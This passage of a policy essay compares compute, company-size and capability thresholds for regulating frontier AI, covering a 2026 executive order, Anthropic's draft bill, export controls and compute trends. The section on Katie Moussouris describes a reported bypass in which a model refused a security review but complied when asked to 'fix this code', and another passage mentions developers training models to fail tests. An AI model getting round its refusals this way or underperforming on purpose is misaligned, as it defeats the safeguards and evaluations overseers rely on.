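Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the largest companies would still need special oversight, because the most capable systems would carry their own risks. This is probably right, but it supports regulating large companies and leaves small firms unregulated. They admit that they have no very good answer for small firms. Strict limits on owning and using powerful models are conceivable, but Ball and Ramakrishnan fear for personal liberty and doubt that such limits would work without close cooperation between governments. They have more confidence in heavy spending to protect critical infrastructure from attacks that use AI, including by giving defenders the most capable models.

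## The case for thresholds on measured capability

A capability threshold would cover dangerous models and exempt harmless ones, regardless of the developer's size. Supporters think a safety rule should restrict whatever is dangerous, and a large training run or budget is not dangerous in itself. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) set out how capability thresholds relate to other kinds. Two of the three have also written in favour of compute thresholds, and they see no conflict because compute would only be used to select which models to test.

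### From compute to capability to risk

Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. More training compute tends to make a model more capable, and a more capable model can give more help to someone who wants to do harm. But the harm also depends on how many such people there are, how skilled and determined they are, and how well society has prepared. Capability is therefore an imperfect proxy for risk, and compute is a worse one because it is only a proxy for capability.

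For this reason, Koessler and colleagues would not use compute to decide whether a company may go ahead with a risky activity, such as releasing a model. A capability threshold can help with that decision. The company may proceed if its model is below the threshold, or if the model is above it and the company has adequate safeguards in place.

In principle, a limit on risk itself would be even better, and other industries have such limits. Under American aviation rules, a failure that would prevent a safe landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider it unacceptable for a plant to expose a member of the public to a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per year. Estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable for limits like these. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies first choose an acceptable level of risk, then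 work out which capabilities would push risk above that level, and make their decisions mainly by testing for those capabilities.

An example with invented numbers shows how the method works. Suppose that 200 people a year try to make a biological weapon and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. The expected number of successes is 200 × 0.00001, or 0.002 a year. Suppose also that society will accept at most 0.005 more expected successes a year. If a model raises each person's chance to p, the increase is 200 × (p − 0.00001), which reaches the limit when p is 0.000035. A model therefore reaches the capability threshold when it makes an attacker 3.5 times as likely to succeed.

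A model that made attackers ten times as likely to succeed would add 0.018 successful attacks a year, well over the limit. If safeguards kept four out of five attackers from getting its help, the model would be just as capable but would add only 0.0036, and the company could release it.

The threshold depends on the assumptions behind it. If the company had assumed 1,000 attackers, the same limit on risk would have put the threshold at 1.5 times instead of 3.5, and the rule would have covered many more models. Koessler and colleagues found a similar error in the policies of companies, which at the time seemed to consider mostly whether an ability could lead to a large harm, and much less how likely that was. They warn that this can make capability thresholds too restrictive, so these thresholds can be overbroad too.

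Many of these abilities also have good uses. A model that helps scientists develop medicines might help terrorists develop toxins. Even a perfectly accurate test of the model's abilities would not show which users meant harm. Crossing a capability threshold therefore normally leads to a demand for safeguards, with a ban or a pause as the last resort.

### How companies write their thresholds

AI companies adopted capability thresholds before governments did. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 of them promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. By then Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published a policy of this kind.

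The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines two levels of cyberattack capability. A model is "High" if it removes an obstacle that now limits attackers, for instance by carrying out a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target by itself. It is "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI requires safeguards before release at both levels, and during development as well for Critical models, since they could do damage from inside the company.

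Anthropic has two levels for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it significantly helps people with basic technical training make known weapons. CB-2 concerns new kinds of weapon. When a model reaches CB-1, Anthropic's measures include filtering out requests for help with weapons and tightening security for the model's weights.

These definitions describe the danger much more directly than a threshold of 10^26 FLOP does. A small firm's model could meet them, while a very expensive model that was useless to attackers would not. But the definitions are also much less exact. Two engineers who know a model's size and training text will calculate about the same compute, but they may disagree about whether its help is "significant" or a target is "reasonably well-defended". Under a voluntary policy, the company settles such questions about its own product, and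 it has an obvious interest in the answer. A separate problem is whether tests are good enough to settle them.

### Executive Order 14409

Koessler and colleagues wrote in 2024 that regulators had not yet used capability thresholds. Two years later the US government adopted a voluntary one. According to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026), the administration changed its mind because several models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, could find and exploit serious software flaws by themselves.

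President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. The order gave several departments 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking the cyber abilities of AI models and determining the score or level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the NSA, which advised on encryption exports in the 1990s, makes that determination after consulting White House and cybersecurity officials. The order sets no threshold for compute or company size. It considers only cyber ability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

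The developer of a covered model can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The government and the developer choose these partners together, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Under the order, the 30 days come before release to these partners, not before public release as news reports often say, so the public could wait longer. Mondaq reports that the government had earlier considered 90 days. The ability that brings a model under review also makes it valuable to defenders, and another part of the order tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

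All of this is voluntary. The order says that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, a client memorandum from the law firm Skadden, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) expect that companies that refuse may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or being chosen as trusted partners. According to Mondaq, participation could become close to mandatory in practice, because a refusal might attract national security scrutiny.

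The order's denial of a licensing power applies only to the order itself, and leaves alone any power the government has under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to require a licence for foreign access to two Anthropic models.

### The unpublished framework

The White House finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline but did not publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reports that the threshold is classified and that officials will share it with developers only "as appropriate". The order did not classify the framework itself. A White House official told Axios that the government does not have to broadcast everything unclassified.

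Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that officials went through the framework on 4 August with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. Axios reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft, but sources for Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* said that these three and Meta had not seen the details before the meeting. These accounts could both be true if the final version differed from the draft.

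By early September the government was under pressure to publish its framework for testing AI models. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported a lawsuit against federal agencies and criticism from the group Protect Democracy. A coalition from the left and the right also asked for publication. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) noted that the preview had largely left out open-source developers. On 10 September CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported still no sign of a release date. By then OpenAI had submitted its Astra model for review, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the process "productive". The companies do not have to say whether they took part, and nobody has to publish the results.

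The government does not appear to have published the framework since. Its public attention moved to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a single page of voluntary promises about internal controls and outside audits. The accord applies to the companies that signed it, so it needs no threshold. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), officials and the companies agreed on 3 December that each company would hire an external auditor by the end of the year and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027.

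The main objection to the secret threshold is that a developer cannot tell in advance whether it covers a model. The developer can check a planned training run against 10^26 FLOP, but not against a threshold it has never seen. Encryption exporters made a similar complaint when officials refused licences for classified reasons. The order does let a developer ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. That probably works well for OpenAI, which deals with these officials regularly. A small developer would have to suspect that its model qualifies and then discuss an unreleased product with officials whose criteria it did not know. Developers of open-weight models have the most reason to want an early answer, because they cannot withdraw a model once people have downloaded it.

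Supporters of secrecy can say that the details would help adversaries. Semafor's *View*, a column on the framework, argues that the reviews mainly give the government early knowledge of what is coming. That knowledge could be valuable for both attack and defence in cyberspace, and a government would want to keep it private anyway. Supporters can also say that a developer who knew the questions could train its model to fail them, as Heim and Koessler warned.

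Both reasons are good ones for hiding the test questions, but much weaker ones for hiding what the test covers. Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* accepts that officials should classify anything that could help someone carry out an attack, but finds no justification for hiding the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging one. Examiners publish a syllabus while keeping the questions secret, and OpenAI and Anthropic publish the wording of their thresholds. With a published definition, most developers could rule themselves out, though some would still be unsure because they would not know the exact level that counts.

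The secrecy probably does limited harm while the framework stays voluntary. Semafor cites a Politico report that the reviews would cover only the top products of American developers and exempt cheaper ones, so most companies may be unaffected. If the government later attached binding duties to the same threshold, companies would have to obey a rule they could not read.

### Anthropic's draft bill

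Anthropic has proposed a federal law that bases its threshold on the harm a model is about to cause. Politico reported on 16 October 2026 that the company had quietly shown a draft to members of Congress, and CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* summarises the report. Under the draft, the government could stop the release or use of a model only when there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of a disaster, meaning damage above $1 billion or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control.

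The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to issue the block, and the draft would bar every other department and agency from suspending a model. Developers would also have to test their models, publish the findings and submit to periodic reviews by independent evaluators registered with the department. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of one of the three kinds would have 72 hours to report it. The developer could pay the evaluator if the payment did not depend on the result.

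The harm test determines only when the government may stop a model, and a separate test determines which developers have duties at all. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the policy framework behind the draft, which Anthropic published in June, covers a developer of very large models only if its yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its yearly budget for AI research exceeds $1 billion. The plan thus uses size to select developers for oversight and reserves intervention for dangerous models, much as Koessler and colleagues recommend for compute and capability.

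This threshold is the least likely to be overbroad of those proposed so far. Ordinary use of a powerful model could continue unless someone showed a specific danger of mass harm. The FRONTIER Act uses the same figures of $1 billion and 50 people, but it lets the Commerce Department suspend a model and defend the decision at a hearing afterwards. Under Anthropic's draft, the model would stay available until a judge agreed to suspend it.

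The draft is more likely to be under-inclusive. In Koessler and colleagues' terms, it sets a limit on risk itself, which they consider too hard to estimate to be the sole basis for a decision. It defines the severity of the harm in numbers, but its likelihood only with the words "foreseeable" and "imminent". Suppose tests showed that a new model could guide an amateur through making a known biological weapon, but nobody knew of any plot to use the model that way. A capability threshold would require safeguards at that point. Under the draft, a judge might well decide that the danger was not yet imminent, and if somebody did begin to use the model to make the weapon, the government might find out too late. Baker Botts observes that none of the incidents AI companies have recently disclosed caused anything like $1 billion of damage or widespread deaths.

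Anthropic has a large interest in the outcome. In June the government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Under the draft bill, the Commerce Department would probably have had to persuade a judge first. The bill would also override some state laws, including California's. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that business interests won out over the company's safety concerns, and that the bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading AI companies had done, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

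The company's interest is a reason to read the draft closely, but it does not settle whether a judge should be involved. A court hearing would give developers a protection that encryption exporters lacked. It is harder to decide what should happen to the model before the judge rules. A bill could let the government suspend it for a few days. Stanciuc (2026) reported on 20 October, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, that the company would revise the draft.

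## The case that AI thresholds repeat the encryption mistake

People began comparing AI thresholds to the encryption limits as soon as a compute figure appeared in an export rule. In January 2025 Christopher Kanan (2025), a professor and AI researcher at the University of Rochester, posted his public comment on the AI Diffusion Rule on the forum Hacker News. One reader replied that the rule resembled the "misguided crypto export laws in the 90s". People made the comparison again in June 2026, when the Commerce Department required a licence for foreign access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. However, many of the critics' arguments don't depend on the history of encryption, and some critics first made them against much milder rules.

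The strength of these arguments depends on whether a threshold forbids something or triggers duties. The key-length limit forbade exports without permission, while the thresholds in California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act trigger duties but let developers keep selling. A reporting threshold that is too low makes some harmless developers file needless reports, whereas a licensing threshold that is too low can deprive customers of the product.

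### A number with no known danger behind it

The computer scientist Sara Hooker objected in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that no government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Larger models produce more toxic text and leak more of their training data, but these problems appear far below either threshold. When she wrote, no model in use exceeded 10^26. The thresholds therefore rested on a belief that more compute would bring new dangers.

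To justify a particular compute threshold, a regulator would have to predict which abilities appear at which amount of compute. Researchers can forecast fairly well how accurately a model will predict text, but Hooker finds that they are poor at forecasting specific abilities. She notes that coding is an exception, having improved quite predictably across ten orders of magnitude of compute. Her objection may therefore be weaker for cyberattacks, which depend on code, than for biological weapons.

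The lower American threshold for biological models, 10^23 FLOP, is both too broad and too easy to avoid. Hooker reports that xTrimoPGLM had already exceeded it sixfold without clearly posing more risk than earlier models. A developer could avoid it by keeping biological data below half of the training data, and would then face only the general threshold, which is a thousand times higher. A single general threshold also burdens multilingual models more, because each added language takes more compute.

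Kanan makes a similar case against the 10^26 figure in the AI Diffusion Rule. He argues that a larger model is not automatically dangerous, that better methods will reduce the compute a given ability requires, and that developers increasingly use compute for answering questions instead of for training. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this extra compute could make a model below the threshold as capable as those above it. Kanan would regulate specific high-risk uses, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with medical software. A reader of his post asked how that would work for models with no particular application. This is a good question because a general chatbot lacks the kind of intended use that a program for reading medical scans has.

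The government eventually gave reasons for the 10^26 threshold. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) calls compute a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance. It says controls on models below 10^26 would be useless because foreign sources already offered such models, and it reports that government experts expected the next generation, above 10^26, to make dangerous activities significantly easier. This is more justification than the National Research Council could find for the 40-bit threshold, but the claim about danger was a forecast.

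A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI replies that every threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and that nobody can show why a speed limit should be 65 miles per hour rather than 66. Hooker could accept this, because on her argument the more serious fault is that the meaning of a compute threshold changes over time. She says fixed thresholds suit quantities whose patterns hardly change, and she lists speed limits among those that work. A car at 65 miles per hour is about as dangerous next year as this year, but a model trained with 10^26 FLOP next year may be much more capable than one trained with the same amount today.

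Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with a moving one. Regulators would examine the top 5 to 10 percent of each year's models, ranked on an index of several measures. This would keep the number of covered models manageable, but it would always cover some models, even if none were dangerous. It would also lose the main advantage of a compute threshold, which is that developers can tell before training whether a model will be covered.

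A better reply from supporters is that most compute thresholds have a limited purpose. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends them only as a filter, as Heim and Koessler do, so a threshold set at the wrong level need not lead to a wrong decision about a model. This limits the harm from an error but doesn't eliminate it. In 2024 the Center for Data Innovation objected even to a proposed federal rule that only required reports. It warned that the rule could miss capable models trained with less compute and could burden open-source projects, which often have no clear owner to do the reporting.

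### When the frontier becomes ordinary

The critics' second argument is Dean Ball's warning that a threshold written for the frontier will eventually reach smaller firms. Forecasts support it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that by the end of 2028, 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP and 81 will exceed 10^26. On this view, a rule can become overbroad even if its text stays the same. The 40-bit limit became overbroad within a few years, as computers got faster and shopping moved to the Internet.

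Regulators could raise the thresholds, and the Institute for Law & AI agrees that they will need updating. Heim and Koessler also see promise in "effective compute", a measure that accounts for better training methods as well as the number of operations. But the encryption limits are a reason to doubt that regulators would act promptly, since officials did not raise the general limit until more than a year after researchers publicly broke a 40-bit key.

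The number of models above a threshold is also a poor measure of the burden by itself. One company may train several of the 81 models, and even 81 is far fewer than the number of software products that used encryption. Developers could probably cope with filing a report for each model, although the forecast also raises concerns about the strain on regulators. Requiring an export licence for each model would affect every foreign customer of those models.

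A threshold is also harder to update when it is part of an export control. One participant in the Hacker News discussion suggested raising the threshold by half every year, which would take 10^26 to about 3.4 × 10^26 after three years. Another answered that the purpose was to keep an adversary behind, so officials should raise the threshold only when the adversary could get an equivalent elsewhere. Both positions are reasonable, but they lead to different rules. A safety regulator can exempt a model once it has proved harmless, but an export official may still want to keep it from a rival because it is useful.

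### Ordinary skills and dangerous skills

Jeremy Howard (2023), a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, opposed licensing AI models before any of the current thresholds became law. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, he argues that strict licensing and surveillance would probably be ineffective or do more harm than good by concentrating power. He sees a delicate balance between defending society and giving it the means to defend itself.

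Katie Moussouris, the founder of the security company Luta Security, makes a more specific version of this argument in the company's June 2026 post, *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. She had read the research paper that led to the June directive. The researchers gave several Anthropic models code with known flaws and code in which they had planted new ones. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but complied when asked to "fix this code". The researchers then worked by hand, in several steps, to turn the output into scripts that tested the repairs.

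Moussouris argues that defenders do this every day when they find a flaw, fix it and test the fix. In her view, a developer cannot remove the skill without making the model worse at repairing software. Jeremy Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune* that she considered the bypass easy but thought the model's value to defenders outweighed the risk. She also joined an open letter led by Alex Stamos, a former security chief of Facebook. According to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), the letter had more than 40 signatories within days. The signatories argued that other leading models had the same weakness, and that the government had "taken the best models away from defenders".

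Moussouris also cites a precedent without a numerical threshold. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement added controls on "intrusion software", meaning tools for breaking into computers. The wording was so broad that it also covered people who reported flaws to software makers or responded to attacks. She spent years in the American expert group that renegotiated it and eventually won exemptions for defensive work. This precedent is a problem for capability thresholds too, because the 2013 rule was meant to describe the danger directly and was still overbroad.

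Supporters of AI rules can reply that encryption mainly protected the people who used it, while AI rules address attacks that could kill or harm many others. This is a strong reply for biological weapons, since very few customers need help making a pathogen more dangerous. It is much weaker for cyberattacks, because a bank that uses a model to find flaws in its own software is protecting itself, just as it does when it encrypts its messages. Cyber ability is also the only ability that counts under Executive Order 14409.

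Moussouris goes too far, however, when she claims that the controls do nothing to impede attackers. She argues that many foreign and open-weight models will match Fable and Mythos within months. Even if she is right, attackers who depended on Anthropic's models would lose several months, which defenders could use to repair software. But defenders would need a capable model to make full use of that time, and the June directive led Anthropic to withdraw Fable and Mythos from them too.

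### Narrow powers used widely

Fourth, critics expect the government to find wider uses for a power even if lawmakers write it narrowly. The training company QA wrote in a sponsored post, which the professional association ISACA published after the June directive, that the government could use the same controls to protect domestic industries or to gain leverage in a diplomatic dispute. QA does not claim that this happened to Anthropic. Moussouris asks whether every American model will come under export control, since the others have nearly the same abilities as Fable 5 and fewer safeguards. In the 1990s, officials stretched their powers by claiming control over programs that did no encryption themselves.

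QA's post also makes the most direct comparison with encryption. It argues that the encryption controls failed because a government cannot restrict mathematics once researchers have published it and competitors can rebuild it. Frontier models are harder to rebuild, however. A competent programmer could write an encryption program from a published description, but someone who has read how a frontier model works still needs tens of thousands of chips to train one. The comparison fits open-weight models much better, because anyone can copy the weights after publication.

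The post is more convincing on how a restriction spreads beyond its targets. The June directive reportedly applied to foreign nationals, wherever they were. Anthropic said it could comply only by disabling the two models for everyone, because an online service does not normally know its users' citizenship. A rule aimed at foreigners reduced what Americans could use, as export controls did in the 1990s when they led to weakened browsers and office programs.

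All this is a stronger argument against broad export powers than against thresholds. The June directive named two models and did not rely on a threshold for compute, company size or capability. A law with a threshold can also require officials to make specific findings and give developers a hearing, as the FRONTIER Act would. But such limits help little if officials can get the same result under an older law that lacks them.

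### When the AI rule is an export licence

The reply that thresholds only trigger duties is wrong about the AI Diffusion Rule. The bureau planned to review most applications to export the weights of covered models under a presumption of denial, meaning it would normally refuse. Companies based in 18 allied countries and territories could avoid the licence if they met security conditions, but Poland, a NATO member, was not on the list. A bank in Warsaw could have used an American model over the Internet but would probably not have been allowed to hold its weights.

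The reply that few people need to exceed the threshold is stronger for AI than for encryption, because most customers need only to use a model, not possess it. That reply fails when the licence covers use, as it does in the June directive.

Supporters cannot always defend an export rule by saying that it targets only catastrophic harms. The bureau cited biological weapons and cyberattacks, but it had also based its earlier chip controls on the fear that foreign armed forces would use AI for planning and logistics. A model that schedules deliveries well for a supermarket could also do so for an army. The government had a similar worry in the 1990s, when it feared that adversaries would use ordinary encryption to stop it from intercepting their messages.

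One good argument for export controls on weights still holds, and it does not apply to reporting rules. A thief who copies the weights can keep them forever and pass them on, so a penalty afterwards comes too late. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) "strongly supports" the rule, mainly to limit China's access to advanced computing. A comment published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that any barrier to spreading American models abroad would reduce the revenue that pays for later models and the usage data that improves them. That objection is weaker against a licence for weights than against an order barring foreign customers from using the models.

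### The disputed facts

Supporters of compute and company-size thresholds, supporters of capability thresholds, and the critics disagree partly about how much risk is worth accepting. They also disagree about several questions that evidence could help settle:

- How closely does training compute track dangerous ability, and for how long? Heim and Koessler think closely enough for a first filter, if regulators update the number. Hooker thinks the relationship changes too quickly for any fixed number.
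- Can tests distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one? A capability threshold depends on it. Those who prefer compute doubt that tests are reliable enough to use alone, and Moussouris's example suggests that a test may detect a skill that defenders need.
- Can developers block dangerous uses and leave ordinary ones alone? Supporters of capability thresholds rely on safeguards to do this. Moussouris thinks it is impossible for the repair of software, and the answer may differ for biology.
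- How soon can foreigners get an equivalent model elsewhere? The Diffusion Rule assumed that American developers had a lead worth protecting, while Moussouris expects it to last only months.
- When officials restricted a frontier model in June 2026, how much ordinary work did they stop, and how much danger did they prevent?

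## How well training compute tracks dangerous capability

Training compute is a fairly good guide to a model's general ability when developers use similar methods. It is a much poorer guide to whether a model can do a specific dangerous task, and any FLOP figure used to mark a level of danger becomes less accurate every year. Heim and Koessler concede most of this but still defend compute thresholds, while Hooker uses it to argue against them.

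### What compute predicts

The cleanest evidence comes from models that one company trained by nearly the same methods with different amounts of compute. Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models within eight months of 2024, with 1 billion to 405 billion weights. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, a blog post by tmychow, used them to relate test scores to the compute spent on pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The resulting curve predicted how much better OpenAI's GPT-4.5 should be than GPT-4, and GPT-4.5 did at least that well. The prediction assumes that GPT-4.5 used ten times as much pre-training compute as GPT-4, which OpenAI has not confirmed.

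*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) draws on more than 200 measurements of how well models built between 2012 and 2023 predicted two standard collections of text. Training methods improved quickly over those years, but growth in compute contributed even more to the models' performance.

Few people would fear a model merely because it predicts text well, so broader tests matter more. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale. Their method gives each model a capability C, and each test a difficulty D and a slope a, and chooses the values that best fit this formula:

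score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50 percent on that test. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The method uses no information about dates or compute, yet the capability of the best models rose in roughly a straight line, by about 0.55 a year. The compute for the largest training runs also grew at a steady rate. These trends fit the view that compute drives general ability, but they would fit equally well with any other driver that grew steadily over the same years, such as spending on data.

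### From general ability to a particular skill

The formula also shows why steady progress can produce a skill rather suddenly. If a test of some dangerous skill has a slope of 4, a model 0.55 below the test's difficulty scores 10 percent and a model 0.55 above it scores 90 percent. At the recent pace of progress, the best models would go from 10 to 90 percent in two years.

If regulators knew how difficult a dangerous skill was, they could estimate how much compute a model needs to reach it. They don't know this for a new skill, because almost every existing model fails and the failures all look alike. Ho and colleagues have this problem with the hardest tests in their collection, and think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of those tests, so models may pass them sooner than the scale predicts.

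The jump is steeper for tasks with many steps. If a cyberattack takes 20 steps in a row and one failure ends it, a model that gets each step right 80 percent of the time completes the attack about 1 percent of the time (0.8^20). At 90 percent per step it succeeds 12 percent of the time, and at 99 percent it succeeds 82 percent of the time. Heim and Koessler point out that some apparent jumps in ability come from grading answers as right or wrong, and that a finer measure would show gradual improvement. That is a fair point about forecasting, but the harm to a victim depends mostly on whether the whole attack succeeds.

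Models of similar general ability also have different strengths. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. The two companies may have trained for different things. Two developers could therefore use the same amount of compute and produce models that are quite different in their usefulness to a hacker. On a few tasks, larger models have done worse than smaller ones, though on some of these tasks performance improved again in still larger models.

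Compute is still useful for choosing which models to test, since nearly all of the most capable general models have needed a lot of it. But for the same reasons, nobody can say how many FLOP of training a model will need before it can help make a weapon.

### How fast the required compute falls

Better methods and data let developers reach the same capability with less training compute each year. If the requirement falls by a factor of r every year, a capability that takes C₀ of compute today will take C₀ / r^t after t years. Researchers agree that r is well above 1 but disagree on most other questions about it.

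| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range given | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 | Text prediction, 2012–2023 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 times | 2 to 50 | Combined test scores |
| MIRI, 2025 | 16 or 60 times | 2 to 200, around a guess of 20 | Test scores, 2023–2025 |
| Epoch AI newsletter | 10 times | 2 to 50 | The author's judgement of the literature |

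The lowest central estimate, from Ho and colleagues, is also the best known. They originally estimated that the compute requirement halves about every 8 months, with a range of 5 to 14 months, which means it falls by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 a year. The much wider range in the table comes from a later calculation with more data in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an opinionated newsletter from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an online essay revised in February 2026, quotes two more figures near the bottom of the range, about 3 times a year from a study of open models' prices and about 4 from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

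The highest estimate is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI. For each level of ability, the author finds the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, then fits a line through them to estimate how fast the compute requirement fell. The median across all levels is a 16-fold drop per year, and an average weighted toward the levels the author trusts most is about 60-fold. These figures measure how fast others catch up with an ability that somebody has already reached, which is the relevant rate for judging an old threshold.

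This method can give implausible answers because there are so few models at each level. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the compute. Epoch AI notes that this pair would imply a 5^12-fold improvement per year, or more than 200 million-fold. Developers have also become better at preparing models for well-known tests, so later models may look more capable than they are. The statistical methods assume that every company's methods are equally good at any given time, and one critic calculated that dropping this assumption could make the true rate as much as nine times slower. No method accounts well for the later stages of training, because companies publish little about the compute they use there.

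The rate may also depend on how much compute a developer has. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) experimentally compares older designs with the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. By Epoch AI's reading, the transformer was about 6 times as efficient as an older network in runs of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If this trend continued to 10^23 FLOP, the gain would exceed 20,000 times, an average of about 2.2 times a year. The switch to the transformer accounted for 72 percent of the measured progress (on a logarithmic scale) at 2023 levels of compute.

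That would support the case for compute thresholds, because if most of the improvement goes to developers who can afford large runs, a small developer gains less than the headline rates suggest and a threshold stays useful for longer. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of the scale to which the result applies, and did not include better training data. A rate of 3 to 10 times a year seems the most reasonable assumption, though the evidence would not rule out either end of the table.

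### Distillation

Better data can come from another model. In distillation, a large "teacher" model answers questions or writes examples, and a smaller "student" model trains on them. An early example was DistilBERT, a compressed version of Google's language model BERT. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT kept 97 percent of BERT's performance with 40 percent fewer weights and about 3 percent of the training compute.

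Researchers usually count only the student model's compute. If a company distilled a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP and reduced compute by the same proportion as DistilBERT did, the student would need 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, far below the American threshold of 10^26 and only just above the European one of 10^25. Developers at the frontier today may save much less. The EU's recital on what to count mentions the compute used to generate synthetic training data, but not the compute used to train the teacher.

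A student model mostly acquires skills its teacher already has, so distillation will not produce a dangerous skill that no existing model has. The first model with that skill has to get it another way, which so far has generally meant a large training run. A compute threshold therefore has a reasonable chance of covering that first model, but a much lower chance of covering the students that follow, which take less compute to train.

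### Reinforcement learning and computation at use

After pre-training, developers improve a model with further methods called post-training. In one method, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. From about September 2024, developers used it to make "reasoning" models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer.

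Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, although it was better at many useful tasks, including coding and search. Every earlier GPT model had taken more than the one before. New post-training methods could cut the pre-training needed for a given performance roughly tenfold. In Epoch's example, a developer that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get an equally good model with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. The saving varies by test, and Epoch calls it a rough estimate.

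OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch thinks this would have taken more time and experiments than competition allowed. Epoch expected the reversal to be temporary, with GPT-6 taking more compute than GPT-4.5. Post-training had been about a hundredth of training compute and was growing as fast as tenfold every four months. At that pace it would match pre-training in eight months, and any further growth would require a larger total compute budget.

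These changes cause two problems for a compute threshold. First, for about two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models were far more capable than it but used less than three times its training compute, so total compute barely reflected the improvement. Second, if the two stages came to use equal amounts of compute, counting only the main run, as Heim and Koessler prefer, would leave out half of the total. The European approach of counting both would work better, but it would bring the difficulties they describe with companies that adapt someone else's model.

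Users can also improve a model's performance after training by letting it write for longer or make more attempts. Running a model takes about two operations per weight for each token. A model that uses 100 billion weights and writes 100,000 tokens about one problem therefore needs 2 × (10^11) × (10^5), or 2 × 10^16 FLOP. A thousand attempts would need 2 × 10^19 FLOP. This is about two millionths of the European threshold, and it would not count towards the threshold anyway, because it isn't training. An attacker with one valuable target can make a great many attempts. Extra attempts help most when the attacker can easily check which one worked, as with breaking into a computer, and much less when each check takes weeks in a laboratory.

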